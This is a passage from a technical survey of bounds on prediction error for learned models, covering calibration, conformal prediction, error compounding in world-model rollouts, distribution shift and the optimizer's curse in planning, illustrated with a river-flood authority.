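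The requirement gets harder to meet as the tests get more access to the model. At the lowest of four levels, a test receives only cases and outcomes. At the second, it also receives the model's prediction for each case, which makes the requirement essentially equivalent to multicalibration over groups about as complex as the tests. At the third level, a test can query the model on other cases, and at the fourth it can read the model's code.

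At the lower two levels, a predictor of size proportional to s/t² is enough however complicated the world is, where s is the size of the largest test. At the upper two levels, Dwork and colleagues show that, under plausible assumptions from complexity theory, the required size can grow faster than any polynomial in s and 1/t.

A model can satisfy this definition and still have a large excess loss. Suppose that every outcome is determined, half of them are 1, and no efficient program can tell which ones. A model that always predicts 50% then passes every efficient test. The true entropy is zero, so the model's excess loss is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats per case. The guarantee covers only what the tests can detect, which may be enough for an authority that cannot detect any more than they can.

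Rare events again require a much larger predictor. If a test accepts only floods that reach the hospital, its probability of accepting differs between real and simulated outcomes by p, the probability of a flood, times the average error on floods. When p is 0.001, detecting an error of 0.1 on floods requires a t of 0.0001, and the s/t² formula gives a predictor 100 million times the size of the test.

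Ordinary training can provide some of this without anyone listing the groups. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) uses the same fact as the correction algorithm: repairing an error in some group lowers the squared loss. If a small network can identify the group, a slightly larger version of the trained network could include the repair. So if no slightly larger network has a much lower loss, no such group has a large error.

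Cao and Vempala prove something similar for text. If a small network could tell k tokens of the model's output from real text with an advantage a, averaged over real prefixes, then a somewhat larger model could reduce the loss by at least a²/(4k) per token. Both results assume that training finds nearly the best network of its size. They are also weak for rare events. An error of 0.3 on one case in a thousand gives an average advantage of 0.0003, which for ten tokens guarantees a possible loss reduction of only about 2 billionths of a nat per token. In practice, no one trains until the remaining possible improvement is that small, so the bound doesn't rule out such an error.

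### Conformal prediction and its limits

Conformal prediction gives ranges instead of probabilities. It assumes only that the records and the new case are exchangeable, meaning every order of them is equally likely. In the split version, the authority trains a model to predict tomorrow's level on some of the records and measures its errors on 10,000 others. The range for a new day is the prediction plus or minus the 9,501st smallest of those errors. The new day's error is equally likely to have any rank among the 10,001, so the range contains the true level with probability at least 95%. This holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model gives wide ranges.

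The 95% is only an average, so if one day in a thousand follows extreme rain, the ranges could miss on all of those days. Barber and colleagues give a crude remedy, which is to raise the overall coverage. This too involves dividing by p, so guaranteeing 95% in every group as rare as one in a thousand takes an overall coverage of 99.995%. With 10,000 held-out days, the method would then need the 10,001st smallest of 10,000 errors, so the range is infinite. With 19,999 days the range is finite, but the largest held-out error sets its width on every day, wet or dry.

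Barber and colleagues proved that no method does essentially better when the guarantee must hold for every group of a given size, including groups nobody could describe in advance, such as exactly the days when the ranges fail. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* lists similar impossibility results for conditional means and medians. The results for means also matter for probabilities, since the probability of a flood is the mean of a quantity that is 1 if the river floods and 0 otherwise.

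Choosing the groups beforehand again solves this problem. If the authority runs the method separately on days after extreme rain, 19 held-out days of that kind are enough for a finite range with 95% coverage. Collecting those 19 days takes about 19,000 days of records, nearly as many as the crude remedy requires, but the ranges for ordinary days stay narrow.

For larger families, Barber and colleagues measure complexity by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points the family can divide in every possible way. They extend the impossibility result, in a slightly stronger setting, to families that can divide almost any 2n + 2 points in every way, where n is the number of records. Their version of split conformal prediction gives ranges close to the best of their kind if the VC dimension is well below pm/(ln m)², where p is the smallest group probability and m is the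 number of held-out records.

A group might consist of all days similar to a given day. If each river record holds 14 numbers, the family of such groups has a VC dimension of 15. With 100,000 held-out records, pn/(ln n)² is 75 for groups that contain a tenth of the days and 0.75 for groups that contain a thousandth. Judging by these figures, the method may work for the larger groups but not the smaller ones, though this is only a rough guide because the theorem leaves a constant unspecified.

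### Do a language model's answers fit together?

The chain-rule bounds assume that the conditional and unconditional answers come from the same distribution Q. For the river model, a program can ensure this by dividing Q's probability of a flood that reaches the hospital by Q's probability of a flood. People usually question a language model in words, one question at a time, and the answers need not fit any single distribution. If they do not, the ε/p bound does not apply.

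Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether seven frontier language models obey the law of total probability. For an event X and a hidden fact that may be true or false, this law requires

P(X) = P(true) × P(X given true) + P(false) × P(X given false).

In one item, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and the prompt gives each source's track record. The hidden fact is whether one source, a newspaper, is careful or careless. The correct probability that it is careful is 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability of closure is 0.307. Potash asked the model for each of these numbers in a separate call, so that no answer could influence another, and compared the model's direct answer for the overall probability with the value implied by its other answers.

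Every model answered the same 1,590 prompts. The table gives the differences in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%. Potash also asked some items in three wordings, to separate inconsistencies that persist from those that change with the wording. An asterisk marks a persistent part whose 95% interval excludes zero.

| Model | Average gap between direct answer and total | Persistent part | Average error against the truth |
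|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08* | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27* | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28* | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35* | 0.50 |

The persistent part is a root mean square over fewer items, so a few large inconsistencies can make it exceed the average gap, as they do for DeepSeek V4-Pro. On average, the best two models' direct answers were within 2 percentage points of their own totals. All seven models were nearly consistent when the prompt stated every number and the task was a simple calculation. The largest gaps came from items that described the evidence in words and asked about several linked claims, where Claude Haiku 5.5 reached 0.80. Asking again and averaging would help GLM 5.3 more than Gemini 3.8 Flash, because GLM's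 gaps mostly changed with the wording while Gemini's mostly persisted. Longer reasoning about the same question made no detectable difference.

A model's answers can agree with each other and still be inaccurate. GPT-6.1 Sol's answers were four times further from the truth than from each other, although part of that error comes from items where the model had to guess what number a word like "usually" meant. A large gap between the direct answer and the total is still a useful warning of error. In every model, answers with gaps above 0.5 had between two and five times the error of answers with gaps below 0.1, partly because two estimates that disagree cannot both be right. The gap does not show which estimate is wrong. For Gemini 3.8 Flash it was more often the direct answer, and for Claude Haiku 5.5 it was more often the total.

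Potash kept only items in which X and the hidden fact had probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, so the test includes no rare events. The check would also be weak for rare events. If the chance of a flood is 0.001, changing the model's probability that water reaches the hospital given a flood from 0.1 to 0.8 changes the total probability that it does by only 0.0007. Potash's measure treats every probability below 0.01 as 0.01, so if water reaches the hospital only in floods, the measure would show no difference between the two answers.

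## How fast does error accumulate when the model is run forward many steps?

In a rollout such as a ten-day river forecast, an error on one day can affect every later day. If we know only a bound on the single-step error, the error in a quantity summed over T steps can grow almost as fast as T². Other assumptions give slower growth, and in some systems old errors fade.

### The simulation lemma

Suppose the authority wants to know how many of the next T days, on average, the river will stay below its warning mark. It runs the model forward many times and averages the counts. Each day below the mark scores 1 and every other day scores 0. The argument below works for any daily score, or reward, between 0 and 1 that depends on the state of the river that day. The value is the expected total reward.

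Let d be the most that the model's distribution for the next state can differ from the true one in TV, whatever the current state. We know today's state, so today's reward has no error. Now suppose that after some number of steps, the rollout's distribution over states is a certain distance from the true one. If the rollout took its next step with the true process, the distance could not grow, because both distributions would go through the same process. Using the model for that step instead changes the result by at most d. After t steps, the distance is therefore at most td, and so is the error in the expected reward on that day. Adding up the days gives

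value error ≤ d × (0 + 1 + … + (T − 1)) = T(T − 1)d/2.

This is the simulation lemma, which *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) credits to Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh. With d = 0.001, the limit is about 5 days out of 100, but about 500 days out of 1,000. Beyond about 2,000 days, the limit exceeds T, the total number of days, and is vacuous. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) attributes some methods' use of only short rollouts, of fewer than about ten steps, to this quadratic growth.

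Lobel and Parr point out that the proof overcounts because it allows the model to misplace another 0.1% of the probability every day, even when the model has already misplaced nearly all of it. They instead track the overlap, the probability that the two distributions still share. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − d of the overlap, so the distance after t steps is at most 1 − (1 − d)^t. The value error is then at most T − (1 − (1 − d)^T)/d, or 368 days out of 1,000.

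No better bound in terms of d alone is possible. Suppose the real river never floods, but the model gives each day a 0.1% chance of starting a flood that never recedes. After 1,000 days, 63% of the rollouts are flooded, and the average rollout has had 368 fewer safe days than the real river. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvements must come from changing the model's training objective, because a sharper analysis would not help.

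### Adding excess losses instead of distances

The distance between whole histories can also serve as the starting point. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives the lemma in both forms, one using this distance and the other using the errors of single steps. Log loss is a convenient way to bound it, because excess losses add up over the steps of a history as they do over the tokens of a document. If the excess averages ε per step, Pinsker's inequality gives

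TV over T steps ≤ √(Tε/2).

For a river model with an ε of 0.02 nats a day, the TV over a ten-day forecast is at most 0.32, and the bound becomes vacuous at 100 days. With the Chinchilla estimate of 0.25 nats per token, the bound becomes vacuous at eight tokens. The model's text may still be good beyond that point, because TV covers every difference anyone could detect between it and real text, and most readers care about only a few of them.

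A coin shows why the two methods differ. The coin lands heads 50% of the time, and the model gives heads 50.1%, so the TV for one toss is 0.001. Adding distances over 1,000 tosses gives a bound of 1, which is vacuous. But the excess loss is 0.000002 nats per toss, so the TV over 1,000 tosses is at most 0.032, and the true figure is about 0.025. The model predicts one extra head on average, which is hard to detect because chance alone typically moves the count by about 16 in either direction. Adding distances gives a looser bound here because it also allows for errors that chance doesn't mask, like the permanent flood.

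The table compares the limits on value error when d is 0.001. The last column assumes the same excess loss per step as for the coin.

| Steps | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr's bound | Log-loss bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.019 |
| 100 | 4.95 | 4.79 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 368 | 21 |
| 10,000 | vacuous | 9,000 | 667 |

Log loss sometimes gives the worse bound. The model with the permanent flood has the same d as the coin model, but its excess loss is 0.001 nats a day, 500 times as much. The log-loss bound on its TV over 1,000 days is 0.71, slightly worse than Lobel and Parr's 0.63. If the real river instead has a 0.1% daily chance of flooding and the model gives flooding zero probability, the excess loss is infinite and only the simulation lemma gives a bound.

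The two methods also require different evidence. The simulation lemma needs a bound on the error in every state, including states that only rollouts reach. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version that needs only the average error over the states that rollouts visit, but the gauge records may not contain those states either. Excess loss is an average over true histories, which held-out records do sample, but no one can calculate it exactly because the entropy is unknown.

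Errors on true histories can bound the error of a rollout that has left them, because a model whose rollouts often left them would have a higher log loss on the true histories. If 30% of ten-day rollouts contained something that never happens on the real river, the TV over ten days would be at least 0.3, and by Pinsker's inequality the total excess loss would be at least 0.18 nats. The bound holds whatever the model predicts after that point. It assumes that people manage the river as they did in the records, so it does not cover plans that a program finds by optimizing against the model.

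### The (1 − e)^T argument

According to a well-known argument, long outputs from language models are almost certain to fail. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, traces its most-cited version to the computer scientist Yann LeCun. If each token has probability e of introducing an error that later tokens cannot repair, an output of T tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^T. Half of all outputs then fail within about 70 tokens if e is 1%, and within about 700 if e is 0.1%.

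The algebra is correct, and Lobel and Parr's proof arrives at the same formula, (1 − d)^t, as a lower bound on the overlap between the two distributions after t steps. The argument about language models treats this worst case as typical. As Miranda notes, it assumes that e is the same for every token, that errors are independent and that nothing corrects them.

If 1% of tokens are wrong and the errors are independent, 37% of 100-token answers are entirely correct. If the same number of errors all fall in one answer out of ten, 90% of answers are entirely correct. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, reports that LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

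Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, question whether e is constant. They cite a measurement that only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context, and argue that the serious errors occur there. If those tokens are wrong 1% of the time and the others are always right, half of outputs have failed by about 770 tokens, compared with about 70 if every token had a 1% error rate. The decay is still exponential. To get slower decay, they have to assume that such tokens become rarer as a text gets longer, and they acknowledge that nobody has measured all the quantities in their formula together.

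Correction makes a larger difference. Suppose an output that is on track has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, and one that has gone wrong has a 10% chance of getting back on track. The probability that it is on track then settles at about 91%. The original formula gives 0.004% after 1,000 steps, but that is the chance that the output never went wrong at all. For a proof or a program, where someone can fix mistakes along the way, usually only the final version matters.

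An automatic checker can make correction reliable. Miranda's example is Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. If a model gets a step wrong 10% of the time but has five independent tries at each step, it has a 99% chance of completing a 1,000-step proof. Without the checker, its chance is practically zero. Miranda proposes fitting both formulas to the success rates of real systems at different lengths, which would show whether their errors behave as the argument requires.

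The bound √(Tε/2) limits only how much more often a model could make mistakes than the people whose text it learned from. A model that matched P exactly would still make mistakes as often as they do.

### When imitation error does not grow

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studies programs that learn to act by copying recordings of an expert. A language model is a special case, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Earlier analyses counted how often the program's action differs from the expert's, and showed that the loss of reward could grow with the square of the number of steps, as in the simulation lemma.

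Foster and colleagues proved that a program trained with log loss can avoid this growth. They assume that the expert's behavior is among the candidates and that the total reward stays within a fixed range R, however many steps there are. The number of candidates, M, must not grow with the number of steps either, which is reasonable when a network uses the same parameters at every step. If the expert always acts the same way in the same state, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

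loss of reward ≤ 8R ln(2M/δ)/n,

where n is the number of recorded runs. For 2^1000 candidates, 100,000 runs and δ = 0.05, the loss is at most 5.6% of R, whether a run has 10 steps or 10,000. If the program can earn up to 1 at every step, R equals T, and the loss can grow in proportion to T instead of T².

The proof is based on the probability that the copy and the expert disagree at least once during a run. Both produce the same history until their first disagreement, so this probability is the same whichever of them is in control. Recordings of the expert are therefore enough to show how often runs contain a disagreement, and the loss in such a run is at most R.

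The guarantee is weaker if the expert acts partly at random. The limit then shrinks only as 1/√n, and when every step has its own reward, the number of runs needed can again grow as T². In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the copies did no worse as runs got longer. Results for language generation mostly agreed, but less clearly.

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) restates a similar bound for sequences, which covers rollouts from a world-model. If P is one of M candidates, then for any score between 0 and 1 that depends on the whole sequence, the model's average score is within √(2 ln(M/δ)/n) of the true average. With the same numbers as before, the bound is 0.12 for sequences of any length, and calculating it doesn't require ε or the entropy.

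But n is the number of whole sequences. If the authority cuts 100,000 consecutive days into ten-day sequences, it has 10,000 of them, and the limit rises to 0.37 even if they are independent. For 100-day sequences, the limit is vacuous. So for a fixed number of days, the limit grows as √T.

### When no candidate is exactly right

Real rivers and text are unlikely to match any candidate exactly. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that in this case, training with log loss can make the error grow with sequence length even when a good candidate exists. They measure error over whole sequences by the squared Hellinger distance, which is close to zero when two distributions are hard to tell apart. In their examples, the best candidate has a small distance at every length T, but the candidate with the lowest log loss has a distance about T times as large, until it levels off at a constant.

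For example, suppose candidate A predicts perfectly except on one prompt in 10,000, where its excess loss is 1 nat per token. Over 1,000 tokens, its excess averages 0.1 nats per text. Candidate B has an excess of 0.00009 nats on every token, or 0.09 nats per text, so B has the lower log loss. But A is wrong about only one text in 10,000, while B's distribution over texts is about 0.17 from the true one in TV if its errors are small biases like those of the coin.

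Rohatgi and colleagues show that changing the loss cannot solve this in general. Any method that adds up a separate loss for each token can produce a model whose distance is larger than the best candidate's by a factor proportional to T. A method that compares whole sequences avoids this factor but is impractical to run. They also prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no fast algorithm can bring the factor close to a constant, even for a simple class of models.

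### Systems that forget errors and systems that multiply them

The bounds so far do not account for how the system itself changes an error. TV also does not measure the error's size. A forecast that puts all its probability on a level 1 cm too high is as far from the truth in TV as one that puts it all on a level 1 m too high.

Suppose a model forecasts a river's level, and each day the existing error is multiplied by a constant factor and the model adds a new error of 1 cm. If the factor is 0.8, the total error levels off at 5 cm. If it is 1, the error is 10 cm after ten days and 30 cm after thirty. If it is 1.5, the error is over a meter after ten days, and after thirty the calculation gives almost 4 km, which means the forecast contains no information. A river level after a storm is closer to the first case, because the extra water drains away. Weather is chaotic, like the last case, so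 extra accuracy extends the forecast only a little. With a factor of 1.5, making every error ten times smaller adds less than six days of useful forecast.

The simulation lemma can be made much tighter when the system's own dynamics shrink errors. Suppose each step of the true process reduces the TV between any two distributions by at least 10%. With d = 0.001, the accumulated distance then never exceeds 0.01, because at that level each step removes at least as much error as the model adds. Over 1,000 steps, this bounds the value error by 10, compared with about 500 under the original lemma.

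In *Certified World Models*, Wang (2026) uses growth rates like these to calculate how many steps ahead a guarantee can hold for models with a built-in symmetry. For example, if pushing a block across a table works the same way from every direction, rotating the scene should rotate the model's prediction and change nothing else. If the symmetry is exact, the model's error is the same in every rotated scene, for any number of steps. If it is approximate, the error can differ between scenes. The limit on that difference grows exponentially in chaotic systems, grows linearly in neutral ones, and levels off in systems where earlier errors fade. The guarantee does not limit the error in the original scene, which may be large.

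Wang calculates the horizon in advance by measuring how the model's next state responds to small changes in the current one. This is useful only if small errors grow at the same rates in the model as in the real system. On Lorenz-96, a 40-variable chaotic system, a network with the right symmetry recovered the full set of growth rates almost exactly, while an ordinary network trained on the same data overestimated the largest rate more than threefold.

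Wang then used each set of rates to schedule new observations, keeping the forecaster and the number of observations the same. Forecasts exceeded the error limit in a median of 10% of cases with the accurate rates and 63% with the inflated ones, which used up the observations too early. These experiments were small. For public world-models without built-in symmetry, the method gives only a candidate horizon, which Wang checks against held-out data. In one family of these models, the horizons did not become steadily more reliable as the models grew.

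### Robot world-models over two minutes

*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the predictions of seven world-models with what happened when real robots and human hands carried out the same movements. Each model is given the first camera image and a recorded sequence of movements, and generates a video of what follows. The tasks are picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. An episode lasts about two minutes and contains several attempts, about 40% of which fail, so a model that always shows success will often be wrong.

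The main score, from 0 to 100, averages three measures: whether each attempt has the right outcome, whether the arms and objects are in the right places, and whether they look right. The table gives the results for five models on one type of robot, the AgiBot G2, with human operators.

| Model | First 30 seconds | Full episode |
|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 73.9 | 63.3 |
| Cosmos 3 | 54.0 | 26.6 |
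| DreamDojo | 50.6 | 27.1 |
| Ctrl-World | 49.6 | 30.4 |
| IRASim | 49.2 | 35.0 |

Below GE-Sim 2.0, the order of the four models reverses between 30 seconds and two minutes, although some of the differences are within the margin of error. A good score over 30 seconds was therefore a poor guide to the score over two minutes. This matters for testing robot-control programs inside a world-model, because *GigaWorld-1* (2026) found that the models reliable for this purpose were those that kept following the robot's actions over long rollouts.

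The full-episode scores include the first 30 seconds, so scores for the later predictions alone would be lower than those in the table. Cosmos 3 scored 67 for position in the first 30 seconds and 25 over the full episode. If every moment counts equally, its average after the first 30 seconds was about 11.

Accuracy falls faster for some kinds of prediction than for others. For one of the models tested on human hands, the outcome score stayed at about 56 while the position score fell from 57 to 24. The models also predicted arm positions much better than object positions. In the first 30 seconds, Cosmos 3 scored 89 for arms and 45 for objects. One likely reason is that the recorded movements keep specifying where the arm should go, so an error in its position can be corrected. If the real gripper misses a fruit but the model shows it succeeding, the later movements don't correct the fruit's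 position.

GE-Sim 2.0 receives the arm's movements as maps aligned with the camera image, which may help it stay accurate. It also started from a model trained on a similar robot, and Duan and colleagues do not claim to have separated the two effects. On a different robot, it led the next-best model by 7 points in the first 30 seconds, down from 20.

The scores cannot be converted into d or ε because they compare one generated video with one real execution. When the same movements can have more than one outcome, such as when the gripper barely holds a fruit, even a model that matched P exactly would sometimes show a different outcome from the real execution.

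## What happens to a bound when the query lies outside the data or is chosen by optimization?

The log-loss bound on rollouts assumes that people manage the river as they did in the records. For queries from other conditions, the error bound grows with how much more common those conditions are among the queries than in the data, and it is infinite for conditions missing from the data. Optimization makes this worse, because a program that searches for the plan with the best predicted outcome tends to find plans whose predicted outcomes are too good.

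### A fixed change in conditions

Suppose that wet weeks make up 10% of the river records but will make up 40% of weeks in a wetter climate, and that the river will respond to a given amount of rain as it always has. Wet weeks will be four times as common as in the records, so errors in wet weeks will count four times as much. In general,

average error under the new conditions ≤ largest density ratio × average error under the old ones,

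where the density ratio of a situation is how many times more common it is among the queries than in the records. If the model is wrong on 1% of recorded days, it will be wrong on at most 4% of days in the new climate. It reaches 4% if all of its errors fall in wet weeks. The inequality holds for any error that is never negative, including excess loss. Conditioning on an event of probability p is a special case, in which the largest ratio is 1/p.

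A bound based on the largest density ratio is sometimes too pessimistic. Suppose that weekly rainfall, on a suitable scale, follows a bell curve, and that the new climate shifts the curve up by one standard deviation. The density ratio then grows without limit as rainfall increases. But if the model is wrong on 1% of recorded days, the worst case is that these are the wettest 1%. Days that wet would make up 9.2% of days in the new climate, so the error rate cannot exceed 9.2%. This reasoning fails for log loss, which has no upper limit.

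A situation that never occurs in the records has an infinite density ratio. A model that is perfect on every recorded situation can still be arbitrarily wrong in this one. If only 5% of future days are unlike any in the records and the rest are like the recorded days, the error rate is still at most about 6%. But every query about opening the dam is outside the records, so the bound on those queries is vacuous.

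### A new valley without a river gauge

The authority might also want to use its model in a neighboring valley where it has rainfall records but no river gauge. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied this kind of problem, with examples such as a spam filter for a new user who has not yet marked any messages. Their bound covers yes-or-no predictions:

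error in the new valley ≤ error in the old valley + D + λ.

D measures how different the inputs are in the two valleys. Any two rules that the training program could have chosen disagree on some share of days in each valley, and D is the largest difference between these two shares over all pairs of rules. λ is the smallest sum of the error rates in both valleys that any single rule achieves.

The proof compares the model with the rule that achieves λ. In the old valley, the fraction of days on which the two disagree is at most the sum of their error rates. In the new valley, that fraction is at most D larger. The model can be wrong there only on days when it disagrees with the rule or the rule is wrong, so adding the rule's error rate in the new valley to the limit on disagreement gives the bound.

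The authority can estimate D from rainfall alone, because whether two rules disagree does not depend on what the river did. This is an advantage over total variation distance, which nobody can estimate accurately from finite samples without assumptions about the distributions. But the estimate needs a lot of data. Even with 100,000 days of rainfall from each valley, the theorem's allowance for sampling error is 24 percentage points if the rules have a VC dimension of 15.

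λ includes an error rate in the new valley, so nobody can estimate it without outcomes from there. Suppose the model is wrong on 5% of days in the old valley, D is 8% and one rule is wrong on only 1% of days in each valley. Ignoring sampling error, the bound is 15%. Now suppose instead that the new river comes from a glacier, so it rises in exactly the weather that makes the old river fall. If the rainfall has the same distribution in both valleys, D is zero, but the model is wrong on 95% of days in the new one. The bound is still correct, because every rule has a total error of 100%, but the rainfall records give no sign of this.

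Ben-David and colleagues say λ appears because they assume no particular relationship between the two places, so they can only compare the model with the best joint rule. The authority would learn more by installing a gauge and recording the outcomes of 100 independent days. As with the 100 held-out floods, these would bound the model's error rate to within 12 percentage points, without requiring the authority to know λ.

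### Storms that the model has never seen

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?*, trained FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on data without tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, then tested it on Category 5 storms. It forecast global weather about as accurately as a version trained on all the data, but it could not forecast the Category 5 storms accurately. When they removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model kept some skill there, apparently because it had learned from strong storms in other basins.

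The density ratio would lead us to expect the similar global scores. Cyclones occupy about 0.5% of grid points in climate simulations, according to a figure cited in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026). A bound on global error therefore allows an error about 200 times as large at those points, even if the model was trained on cyclones. It places no limit on the error for Category 5 storms missing from the training data.

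Chalumeau and colleagues tested newer AI weather models on 178 cyclones. One of them, FGN, predicted storm positions better than the leading physics-based system for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score. The AI models' advantage was larger near cyclones than over the whole globe, so they had not simply gained accuracy in common weather by losing it in storms. But FGN and another leading model, GenCast, still underestimated peak winds, probably because both learned mainly from a reconstruction of past weather that understates these winds.

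These newer results are consistent with those of Sun and colleagues, because the newer models' training data still included strong storms. They show that rare events can be predictable when the training data include some examples.

### The optimizer's curse

So far the queries have not depended on the model. Suppose the authority uses the model to compare 1,000 schedules for opening and closing its gates, and picks the one with the lowest predicted flood damage. Suppose all 1,000 schedules would lead to the same flood damage, and the model's errors are independent and follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of $1 million. The damage under the chosen schedule will then exceed the prediction by about $3.2 million on average.

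No single prediction is biased, but the authority chose the schedule because its prediction was low, and here the only reason for a low prediction is error. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. It works like the selection of a trained model for its score on the training data, and it grows slowly with the number of options:

| Equally good options compared | Average overrating of the best-looking one (standard deviations) |
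|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

The authority is disappointed but loses nothing by its choice if the options are equally good. When they differ, some of the predicted advantage is real. If the true damages also follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $1 million, the best-looking of 1,000 schedules appears to be $4.6 million better than average, and on average half of this advantage is real. If the errors have a standard deviation of $3 million instead, only a tenth is real. Someone who knew both standard deviations could correct the prediction by shrinking it towards the average.

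The problem is worse when the model's errors are larger for some schedules than for others. Suppose 990 of the schedules resemble past practice, and their errors have a standard deviation of $1 million. The other ten are unlike anything in the records, and their errors have a standard deviation of $10 million. If all 1,000 are equally good, the schedule with the best prediction is one of those ten about 99% of the time. The model's average error across all the schedules would look reasonable, but the authority would almost always pick a schedule on which the records offer very little guidance.

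*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) describes the same problem in robots that plan with a learned model. The planner repeatedly selects action sequences whose outcomes the model predicts too favorably. The paper adds that an optimized plan need not leave the training distribution.

### How much a planner can lose

If a model's predicted cost for every plan is within g of the true cost, a planner that picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost loses at most 2g compared with the best plan. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves this in three steps. The chosen plan's true cost is at most its predicted cost plus g. Its predicted cost is no higher than the best plan's, because the planner chose it. The best plan's predicted cost is at most its true cost plus g.

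The bound requires g to cover every plan that the planner considers. The paper's abstract mentions only the error at the chosen plan, but a small error there is not enough. Suppose schedule A will cause $5 million of damage and the model predicts exactly that. Schedule B will cause $1 million, but the model predicts $6 million. The planner picks A, which causes $4 million more damage than B.

A more precise form of the bound uses only two plans:

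loss ≤ overestimate of the best plan's cost + underestimate of the chosen plan's cost.

The authority cannot check the first of these terms directly because it does not know which plan is best. It can at least try to avoid underestimates, which You et al. call "holes", where the model predicts that a plan will do well but the plan turns out badly.

Average prediction error bounds neither term unless the density ratio is finite. If every situation is at most ten times as common under the candidate plans as in the data, the average squared error under those plans is at most ten times the average on the data. If some plans lead outside the data, a model with no error on the data can be wrong by any amount there.

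You et al. also ran experiments with small models that planned how to move between rooms and how to push an object to a target. Across all runs, the rank correlation between prediction error on held-out data and success was 0.024, or practically none. Accuracy on the situations the planner reached had a correlation of 0.62 with success. In one training run, the version with the lowest prediction error succeeded 90% of the time, while a version saved one pass earlier succeeded 98%.

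These experiments used only three random seeds per setting, and choosing a model by its accuracy on the planner's situations did no better than choosing it by its measured success. The paper also concludes from the mathematics that the correlation between average error and success must approach zero. This does not follow, because even without a guarantee, the correlation could be strong in practice if models that predict recorded situations well also tend to predict new ones well.

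### Coverage and pessimism

Offline reinforcement learning means learning to act from a fixed set of records, without trying anything out. In its theory, a coverage coefficient measures how far a plan departs from the records. It is the largest factor by which any combination of situation and action is more common under the plan than in the records.

Suppose operators opened a small relief channel on a random 1% of recorded days. For a plan that opens it every day, the coefficient is at least 100. A run of ten daily openings is 10^20 times as common under the plan as in the records, but the coefficient can be much smaller than 10^20. A river that is low after nine days with the channel open may look like one that is low after a dry spell, and the records contain many such days. If the model captures everything relevant about the river's present state, it can combine what it learned from different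 days.

*Dual-Frontier* combines such coefficients with the simulation lemma. If the model's one-step TV averages 0.001 over the recorded days, the lemma limits the error in the expected number of safe days to 0.045 over ten days of the usual management. If the coefficient is 100 for the plan that opens the channel every day, the limit for that plan is 4.5 days. The coefficient for opening the dam is infinite, so the method gives no finite bound for that action.

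A planner that maximizes predicted value needs good coverage of every plan that might look attractive. Pessimism weakens this requirement. Let b be a limit on the prediction error for each plan, larger for plans that the records cover poorly. A pessimistic planner picks the plan with the highest predicted value minus b. The true value of that plan is at least its predicted value minus b, which is at least the same quantity for the best plan, which in turn is at least the best plan's true value minus 2b. So

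loss ≤ 2 × the error limit for the best plan.

The records then need to cover only one good plan, rather than every plan the model might overrate. The same argument works with any other plan in place of the best one, so the planner does nearly as well as any plan the records cover well.

For example, suppose the model predicts 8 safe days if the channel stays shut, with an error of at most 0.5, and 9.5 safe days if it opens every day, with an error of at most 4.5. An ordinary planner chooses the higher prediction and opens the channel, which guarantees only 5 safe days. A pessimistic planner keeps the channel shut because that has the higher guarantee, 7.5 days. It may miss a better plan, since opening the channel could give 9.5 safe days.

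The guarantee requires error limits that are correct for all plans at once, but in practice, methods often only estimate these limits. For example, MOPO (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) subtracts an estimate of the model's uncertainty from the reward at each step. If that estimate is too small for some plans, the optimizer will tend to choose those plans, and their predicted values will again tend to be too high.

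Running more trials can also improve the coverage. *World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026) considers a robot that chooses what to try while it gathers data. The paper proves that, under assumptions that make the dynamics and rewards linear in known features, the robot's planning loss shrinks in proportion to 1/(κ√K), apart from logarithmic factors. K is the number of training episodes, and κ measures how well the best exploration strategy covers the features that are hardest to reach. If κ is half as large, the same guarantee requires four times as many episodes.

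Searching more candidates does not make up for poor data coverage. In one analysis of a single planning step, the loss from comparing too few candidates shrinks as their number grows, but the term for the model's own error does not. In a six-dimensional goal space, halving the loss from limited search takes 64 times as many candidates.

### Planning in a learned representation

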